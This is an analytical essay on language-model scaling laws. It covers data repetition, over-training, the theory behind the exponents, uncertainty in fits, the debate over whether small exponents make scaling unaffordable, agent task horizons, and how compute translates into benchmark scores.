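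The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. In an earlier formula, by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, the first repeat helps almost as much as new text, and later repeats help less and less until they add nothing. The formula never predicts that repetition will make the model worse.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to one billion parameters, with up to 16 passes over the same text, and found that too much repetition raised the loss. The models were overfitting, and large models did so sooner. Their simplest formula counts repeated tokens at full value but adds a penalty:

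L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and P is a fitted constant. More elaborate versions that let the penalty grow faster than linearly in R and N/U fit better.

The researchers then tested the model size and number of passes that each formula gives as best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives 700 million parameters and ten passes, because it counts repeated text as new. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the most elaborate new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had the lowest loss, 0.14 nats below that of the 700-million-parameter model, with the same compute and text. Stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero during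 training, cut the overfitting constant by about 70%.

These experiments probably exaggerate how much repetition would hurt a frontier run. The recommended models had between 1.4 and 4.4 parameters per unique token, whereas a compute-optimal model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens. In the simple formula the penalty is proportional to that ratio, so each extra pass would do far less damage if P stayed the same at larger scale. Repeating a large collection of text a few times therefore seems to stretch it with little penalty, although nobody can infer the exact benefit from models this small.

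Text written by models could also extend the supply, but a token of it may not improve a model as much as a token of human text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers on text sampled from simpler language models. The exponent for parameters changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Coefficients fitted to one kind of text may therefore not apply to another, so a developer would need new test runs before counting synthetic tokens in D. The experiment did not measure how well training on such text prepares a model for human text.

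### Why developers train small models for longer

The best split minimises training compute alone. When the model is in use, every input or output token takes about 2N FLOP, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as it is in service. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models with far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately over-trained for this reason. The *K2-Horizon* team trained its dense 32B model on about 680 tokens per parameter and its 3.7B model on about 5,800.

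The refit shows what this costs. Each model in the table below reaches the same loss as the best model for Chinchilla's budget.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 93 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ |

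Halving the model adds 26% to the training compute and halves the compute for each token it later processes. The smaller model uses less compute in total after about 2.1 trillion tokens of use, or roughly four 500-token answers for each of a billion people. Halving it again multiplies the training compute by 3.5, and total compute falls below that of the half-size model only after about 52 trillion tokens of use. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would reach the target loss, because the parameter penalty alone would exceed the reducible loss.

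The first halving takes little extra compute because the loss changes slowly near the best split. Kaplan and colleagues found the same with their own formula, in which models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute. A training run can therefore use several times the compute-optimal amount and still lower total energy use, if enough people use the model. Such a run also needs much more text, and the smallest model in the table needs 18 times as much as the largest.

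### Why the exponents have the values they do

If researchers knew what sets the exponents, they could tell whether better methods might raise them and so reduce the compute needed for every later gain. Several theories disagree about whether the data or the network sets the exponents.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways examples can vary. Suppose the data have d dimensions and a network with N parameters divides them into about N cells. Each cell then has a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network approximates the right answer with a linear function within each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), so the exponent is 4/d. An exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions,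 while Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 implies about 53. The rule is hard to test on language because the measured exponent depends so heavily on the form of the fit.

A 2025 theory by Liu and colleagues attributes the scaling law more to the network. A model represents far more features of language than its width has room for, so the features overlap and interfere, which is called superposition. The average interference between two features is inversely proportional to the width, and in this account the loss is too. If developers increase the number of layers in proportion to the width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the exponent for parameters is one-third, close to the 0.34 and 0.35 of the two Chinchilla fits.

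Other theories start from power laws in language itself, such as the rapid fall in frequency from common words to rare ones. Theorists have shown that such patterns produce power laws in the loss of simple linear models. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a transformer's loss can follow a power law without such patterns in the data. They joined about 8,000 points at random with 50,000 links and generated walks that moved from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next step. The loss followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, even though neither the network of points nor the walks contained one.

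This shows that scaling laws don't require power laws in the data, but it doesn't show what sets the much smaller exponents for language. None of these theories can yet replace fitting a scaling law to small training runs.

### How the fits fail

A scaling law can predict the loss accurately and still give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach it, because the curve is so flat. At Chinchilla's budget, the refit predicts a loss of 1.97 nats. A 1% error in that figure changes the compute estimate by a factor of 2.1.

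Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much a scaling law can vary and still fit the data. They took four published sets of runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way, and searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well. They then extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. For the same target loss, the most pessimistic curve predicted 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one, depending on the set. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit. Better optimisation cannot remove all of it, because on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

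The formula itself may be wrong as well. It adds the penalties for parameters and data separately, which implies that the benefit of more text does not depend on the size of the model. Videau and colleagues found that it does, and that the Chinchilla formula errs most where a model has very little text or a great deal for its size. They proposed

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which reduces to the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. The compute exponent becomes k × αβ/(α+β), with newly fitted values of α and β. On their own runs, the error for the largest models fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's runs it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the advantage at long range is not yet secure. The errors at the extremes are a warning about the over-training table above, whose last row lies well outside the region where the Chinchilla formula works best.

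The methods that avoid this formula also have problems. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the second method of Hoffmann and colleagues, which fits a symmetrical parabola to loss curves that may be lopsided or poorly centred. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size fall below a straight line at high compute, so even smaller models may be best for large budgets. Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing the two-variable formula with a small neural network that interpolates between the runs. This predicts losses better within the measured range, but a developer who wants to price a run hundreds of times larger still has to choose a curve and extend it. Mlodozeniec and Frei's results suggest that the compute estimate from such a long extrapolation is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

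## Testing the claim that small exponents make scaling unaffordable

With a compute exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. With 0.178, the value from the refit of the Chinchilla data, it takes 49 times as much. Some physicists have used exponents at the low end of this range to argue that scaling is already unsustainable. They treat loss as a measure of error and a small fall in loss as a small gain.

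### The comparison with numerical simulation

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) starts from computer simulation, where researchers know how fast the error falls as they add grid points or random samples. If the error is proportional to resources raised to the power −a, halving it takes 2^(1/a) times the resources.

| Method | Exponent a | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
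|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid, one dimension | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Monte Carlo (random sampling) | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, rounded exponent | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| Language model, Kaplan's compute exponent | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Scientists already regard Monte Carlo methods as computationally demanding and use them mainly where grid-based methods fail. Coveney and Succi call an exponent of 0.1 a generous estimate for language models, since all of Kaplan and colleagues' exponents are lower. In a follow-up, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) make the same point by noting that halving the error at that exponent takes 1,024 times the resources. A developer that doubled its resources every year would need ten years to reach that level.

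Coveney and Succi accept that the scaling exponents have stayed positive, so more resources still improve the result. They reserve the word "wall" for a negative exponent, where more resources make the result worse. But they argue that the gains are too small for their price, above all in science, where users need very low error rates. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o and, in their view, brought no substantial improvement in mathematics or science. They suggest that rare, large fluctuations inside the models keep the exponents low, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that explanation.

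The philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar calculation in January 2025, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so with an exponent of 0.05, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy. On Kaplan and colleagues' chart, the loss halves from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days, a factor of a million. Ord adds that better algorithms have not changed the exponent. They lower the compute needed for a given quality by about a factor of three each year, but the same proportional gain in accuracy still requires the same multiple of compute.

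### What the floor does to the figures

The main objection is that all these figures are based on the total loss, which includes the irreducible part. Succi and colleagues attribute the objection to Liu and colleagues, who also proposed the superposition theory of the exponents.

In the refit, the total loss at Chinchilla's budget is 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 are irreducible. Half of the total would be 0.99 nats, which is below the irreducible loss, so neither 1,024 times the compute nor a million times would reach it. More compute can halve only the reducible loss.

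Ord's millionfold figure accurately describes the small models on the chart. Halving the loss again, from 3 to 1.5, would raise compute to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days, past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail. Ord also notes that the Chinchilla curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. A floor on the loss produces the same bend, because the total loss levels off even though the reducible loss still follows a power law.

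### The reply, worked on the same numbers

Succi and colleagues accept that there may be a floor, but argue that it leaves the regime unsustainable. They write the loss as

L = p + (1 − p) × N^(−1/3)

where N is the amount of resources relative to a starting point, the loss at that point is 1, and p is the floor. They then calculate a "running exponent", the percentage fall in total loss from 1% more resources. For this formula it equals

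running exponent = 1/3 × reducible loss ÷ total loss

As the reducible loss shrinks, the running exponent falls from near one-third towards zero, passing through the range of 0.05 to 0.1. The reducible loss drops below the floor once N exceeds ((1 − p)/p)³, where p is the floor as a fraction of the starting loss. For a floor of 1%, that threshold is about a million, and Succi and colleagues infer that modern models are far beyond it. The table uses a floor of 10%.

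| Resources N | Reducible loss | Total loss | Running exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| 729 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.17 |
| 9,261 | 0.043 | 0.143 | 0.10 |
| 9.5 million | 0.004 | 0.104 | 0.014 |

In the third row the running exponent is exactly 0.1, so by the original argument 1,024 times the resources should halve the loss. The fourth row has 1,024 times the resources, and its total loss is only 27% lower. A halving would need a loss of 0.071, which the floor of 0.1 rules out. Yet the same increase removes 90% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes eight times the resources from any row. (Eight is the multiple for parameters alone, compared with 49 for compute in the refit.)

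Succi and colleagues are right that a floor lowers the effective exponent, but this does not show that scaling is failing. A model that predicted text perfectly would have an effective exponent of zero, so a low value is equally consistent with a poor method and with one that has almost nothing left to learn. They also object that a sound numerical method's error should vanish with unlimited resources. That is a fair test of a simulation, whose equations have an exact solution, but the floor in language comes from the text itself. Their use of the 4/d rule has a similar problem. The rule was derived for an error that shrinks to zero, so it applies to the reducible loss, whose exponent for parameters is about one-third.

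The original claim is partly right, because returns measured in loss diminish steeply with or without the floor. Halving the loss above the floor still takes 49 times the compute, whereas halving the error of a Monte Carlo estimate takes only four times the samples. Each further reduction of a fixed number of nats also multiplies the compute by more than the last one did. Whether this makes scaling unaffordable depends on how much a small fall in loss is worth.

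### Small gains per token over a long text

A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so small differences per token compound. If the loss falls by δ nats per token, a typical text of n tokens becomes e^(nδ) times as probable. A fall of 0.05 nats makes the right token about 5% more probable, but it makes a 500-token text e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as probable.

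That factor does not make the model's answers 70 billion times better. Any particular 500-token text remains extremely improbable, and nobody needs a model to reproduce one word for word. Coveney and Succi call loss a "pseudo-metric" because slightly wrong predictions of the next word are often harmless. This weakens their case, because if loss is a poor guide to quality, a small fall in loss is weak evidence that quality improved only slightly.

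A more useful measure is the length of text needed to tell human writing from the model's. If a judge knows the true probabilities of human text, each token of a human text gives the judge evidence that the model did not write it, equal on average to the reducible loss. At 0.157 nats per token, the judge goes from even odds to 100 to 1 in about 29 tokens. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length needed, to about 59 tokens, but takes 49 times the compute.

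### Step accuracy and the length of a task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same reasoning to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it completes with success rate s is then

H = ln s / ln p

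At a step accuracy of 99%, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps (0.693 ÷ 0.01005). At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of 693 steps. A rise of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a chart of step accuracy, therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
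|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

The last column supports Coveney and Succi's concern about reliability. Whatever a model's accuracy per step, the longest task it can complete 99% of the time is 1/69 as long as the longest it can complete half the time.

The formula also doesn't account for how much compute the extra accuracy takes. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% means cutting the error rate tenfold. If step errors fell with compute as slowly as the reducible loss does, that would take about 400,000 times the compute. Compounding makes small gains in accuracy valuable, but it doesn't reduce the compute they take. Scaling is worthwhile only if step errors fall faster than loss or long tasks are worth far more than short ones.

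Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep up a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from two open families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and answered without writing out their reasoning.

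All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink as models grew. The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. The experiment is good evidence that size can improve reliability after single-step accuracy has almost stopped rising, but it does not measure how much compute that improvement takes.

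### When errors are not independent

In the same experiment, models became less accurate as the turns went on, which violated the formula's assumption of constant accuracy. Accuracy fell partly because the context grew longer and partly because it contained the models' own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that had a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well with a long, error-free history, but increasing model size did not remove the effect of past errors.

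Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the errors. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. The largest non-reasoning models failed beyond about six steps, while GPT-5, the best reasoning model tested in 2025, completed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. But reasoning uses extra tokens for every answer, which a scaling law for training loss does not include.

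On other tasks, models do better than they would if their errors were independent. *APIFlow-Bench*, a 2026 test of agents on chains of software requests, found that GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the steps when it attempted them separately. If its errors were independent, it would pass 35% of 20-step chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the difference comes from the grading, which does not check every intermediate step in a chain. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes, though not reliably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

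Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is roughly constant for each minute of work a task would take a human. The success rate would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026, after analyses suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't show whether the risk declines within a task. If some tasks are harder than others throughout, the agent fails most of the hard ones early, and the curve for all tasks combined flattens even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

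Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models did the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. Average accuracy on those shared steps was lower in the longer task every time, so step accuracy measured on short tasks can overestimate step accuracy on long ones. The formula's 69 and 693 steps are best read as a baseline, since real agents may do better if they repair errors or worse if they build on them.

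### Progress per year and progress per unit of compute

Ord's conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox* is less pessimistic than the 20th power suggests. Returns per unit of compute are poor, but progress over time has been fast because developers increased compute so quickly. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. By Kaplan's exponent, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%, yet users could easily see the improvement. Developers also had plenty of room to increase spending, since a large company could afford runs even thousands of times larger than the biggest earlier experiments.

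Ord argues that the spending may be worthwhile if financial returns rise much faster than technical quality, for example because a slightly better system can take over a whole job. This is a possibility, not a measured result, but the physicists' argument leaves it out. The exponent gives the multiple by which resources must rise for a given improvement, but affordability also depends on the starting cost, the value of the result and the supply of chips and electricity.

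Evidence since 2025 has counted against the claim that improvements are marginal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, that it has timed human experts on. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate against human completion time, and defines the model's "time horizon" as the task length at which success is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

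The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Sinha and colleagues cite the earlier trend, a doubling every seven months.

The exact time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from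 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the older growth therefore looks more impressive than it was, but the rise since March 2025 started above 30 minutes.

Success on tidy tasks also overstates what agents can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. METR did not measure these extrapolated horizons, but it also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. The gap is a good reason to discount the 27 hours as a forecast of useful work, but the growth on tasks of a comparable kind is still more than marginal.

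METR's trend plots the horizon against time, so it can't show that scaling is affordable. A rough calculation suggests that larger pre-training runs explain little of the trend. Ord cites estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithmic progress adds a further factor of three, which together would increase effective compute about 60-fold in the 20 months from March 2025. If step errors followed the reducible loss in the refit, that increase would only have doubled the horizon, but the measured horizon grew about 27-fold. The comparison is approximate because the tasks changed, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap. Step errors must have fallen much faster than the loss formula implies. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning improve models in ways the formula doesn't cover, but they use additional compute.

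## Converting compute into benchmark accuracy

Because loss is a poor predictor of what a model can do, some researchers fit benchmark scores directly to training compute. They usually use an S-shaped curve, which is flat for small models, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A simple power law does not work because scores start near the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%.

### Why the curve is S-shaped

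A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. A very small model can only guess, and extra compute barely raises its score until it begins to get the easiest questions right. Most questions are usually of medium difficulty, so the score rises fastest as the model becomes able to answer those. After that, only the hardest questions are left, and each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer correct answers.

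The logistic curve describes this with two constants. If y is the share of right answers, the odds are y/(1 − y) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here b is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute. The score y rises at a rate of b × y × (1 − y) per tenfold increase in compute, so the same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near either end of the scale. With b = 0.79, the rate is 20 points at a score of 50%, 7 points at 90% and 0.8 points at 99%.

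Published scores show parts of this S-curve. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. This straight-line rise must be the middle of the S-curve, because it can't continue indefinitely. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and just over four more tenfold increases at the same rate would take the score past 100%.

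### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated b from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten possible answers per question. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The researchers collected the number of training tokens largely by hand and calculated compute as 6ND. They then fitted

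log-odds = constant + b × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The models are grouped into three periods by release date. The period effect is shared by all models in the same period, so it captures methods that spread across the field. The developer effect captures whatever one company's models have in common, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

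The estimate of b was 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19, for scores corrected for guessing. With ten possible answers, guessing gives 10%, so a raw score of 55%, halfway between 10% and 100%, becomes 50%. Log-odds are undefined for a model that does no better than guessing, because its corrected score is zero or less.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in log-odds across all the models, and 47% remained specific to individual models after the regression accounted for compute, period and developer. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile converted compute into score 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The curve therefore predicts the average score fairly well but any particular model's score poorly. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because 770 of the leaderboard's models derive from only 211 base models.

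### The price of a higher score

Rearranging the regression gives the compute needed for a higher score with methods held fixed:

compute multiple = 10^(gain in log-odds ÷ b)

Going from 90% to 95% accuracy raises the odds of a correct answer from 9 to 19, which adds ln(19/9) = 0.747 to the log-odds. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.947, so the gain takes 10^0.947, or about 9, times as much compute. The table shows the same calculation for other steps. Its last column uses the lower coefficient, 0.467, that Mertens and colleagues found for the 61 larger models from major developers.

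| Rise in corrected score | Gain in log-odds | Compute multiple, all models | Compute multiple, larger models from major developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.44 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.54 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.81 | 11 | 55 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.75 | 8.9 | 40 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.65 | 120 | 3,400 |

If a training run uses 10 GWh (an invented figure) to reach 90% accuracy, reaching 95% on the same hardware would take about 89 GWh. Reaching 99% would take 11 TWh, roughly the electricity a million American homes use in a year.

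The multiples are sensitive to b. Within one standard error of b, going from 90% to 95% accuracy takes between 6 and 18 times the compute, and going from 95% to 99% takes between 48 and 580 times. The last column covers the models closest to the frontier, but it may overstate the compute needed, because random errors in the compute figures flatten a fitted slope, and developers of large models often don't publish the numbers needed to calculate compute.

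Even so, the share of wrong answers seems to fall faster than loss as compute grows. Near the top of the scale, halving the share of wrong answers takes about 7.6 times the compute with the main coefficient, or 30 times with the lower one. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute in the Chinchilla refit. This fits the evidence from agents, whose errors also fell faster than the loss formula implied.

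### What distorts the conversion

Errors in a test's answer key put the ceiling below 100%. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, so that a perfect model would score 95%. A rise from 85% to 90% then halves the remaining gap and takes about 9 times the compute, but assuming a ceiling of 100% would give an estimate of 4 times. No model could score 99% unless it had memorised the wrong answers. Such faults seem to be common. When Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026, it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

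Saturation makes the compute estimate noisy as well as large. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 97% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and one standard error either way spans a 13-fold range of compute. Error matters much less in the middle of the scale. Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond often have a standard error of about three points, which at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute is a factor of 1.8 in each direction.

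Training on test material inflates a model's scores. It also inflates estimates of progress, because newer models train on more recent text, which is more likely to contain published test questions and discussions of them. In a regression like that of Mertens and colleagues, the extra points would look like an improvement in methods.

Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the spread in efficiency among a developer's models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, possibly because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* relies less on any single test because it combines many benchmarks into one scale, but the ranking still depends on which benchmarks it includes. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on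 software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index restricted to mathematics. On the software version it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### A curve through two models

An S-curve can look convincing even when little evidence supports it. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) drew one for MMLU-Pro accuracy that reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Shukla treats 90% as a rough stand-in for artificial general intelligence and concludes that scale alone will not achieve it.

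The curve is fitted to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. A logistic curve with two adjustable constants passes exactly through any two points, so there are no leftover errors to show whether the fit is bad. Two points also cannot determine the curve's ceiling. If models scored 60% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 80% at 10²⁵, a curve with a ceiling of 100% would predict 91% at 10²⁶, and one with a ceiling of 85% would predict 84%, though both fit the two points exactly.

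The anchors' positions are also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 70B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times Shukla's figure, and its table lists Claude models without a compute estimate. With Epoch AI's figure for Llama, the two anchors would have almost the same compute, and the curve between them would be nearly vertical.

Shukla also applies the exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues to compute, but in their formula it is the exponent for the number of parameters. The compute exponent from the same fit is about 0.155. The chart's uncertainty band doesn't account for this error, because it varies the exponent by only 25% and keeps the anchors fixed.

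Shukla is right that each additional percentage point takes more compute near the top of a benchmark, as on any S-curve. The curve flattens because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On a harder test, the same models would be on the steep part of a new curve.

### How much comes from compute

The compute estimates so far assume fixed methods, but methods have improved quickly. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) reports the same pattern for later models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, which beat older models trained with equal compute.

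Mertens and colleagues used their regression to estimate how much each factor contributed in two comparisons. One tracks the best model from the first period to the last, and the other tracks the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%. The lower rows of the table give these contributions in log-odds.

| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B |
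| Corrected score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

At the frontier, compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's predicted performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80–90%. They conclude that leading developers get ahead mainly by using more compute, and that progress at the frontier may slow if compute stops growing so fast.

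That percentage is uncertain because it depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 40 times Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier run. If GPT-4.5 had used 10²⁶ FLOP, the same coefficient would attribute 1.7 of the 2.5 points gained in log-odds to compute, or about two-thirds.

Mertens and colleagues checked their result by leaving out such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best remaining model, with 10^25.8 FLOP. Compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5. But 10^25.8 is what 6ND gives when N includes all 671 billion of the model's parameters, and only 37 billion are active. Using the active count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and lowers the contribution of compute to about +0.5, less than that of shared progress. This shows that the 80–90% figure depends heavily on uncertain or miscounted compute. It is not a new estimate of the share, because correcting every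 mixture-of-experts model would also change the coefficient.

Shared progress between the first and last periods, which are roughly a year and a half apart, is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5. All of this gain had appeared by the middle period. Among the 122 models from major developers, the multiplier is only about 2.2 and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Part of the 7.5-fold gain may therefore reflect smaller developers adopting methods that the leaders already used.

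Methods had a much larger effect in the second comparison. The compute needed for a corrected score of 15% fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. This is consistent with the steep fall in the price of a given level of performance. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes that fall as faster than for any other transformative technology.

Some of the saving, however, comes from not counting all the compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the distillation. A developer that already has the large model can make many small ones with little extra compute, but one that starts from nothing has to train the large model first.

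The measured rate also depends on the chosen score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an earlier study of image classifiers, gives a halving time of 7.7 months for the compute required to reach 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%. The 50-fold fall at a score of 15% therefore can't be assumed to hold at a score of 80%.

### Halving every eight months

For a longer record, researchers have gone back to loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of newspaper text. They began with the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each training token count for more as the years passed:

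effective N = N × e^(gt) and effective D = D × e^(ht)

where t is the time in years and g and h are fitted rates. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. The best estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every eight months is the same as a 2.8-fold gain each year, close to the threefold figure that Ord cites.

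At this rate, better methods would have produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while the compute actually used grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the performance improvement to compute and the rest to methods. They warn against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, because no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold and some methods may help only at certain scales. The figure also includes gains from better training data, which their formula can't separate from gains from better algorithms.

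### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

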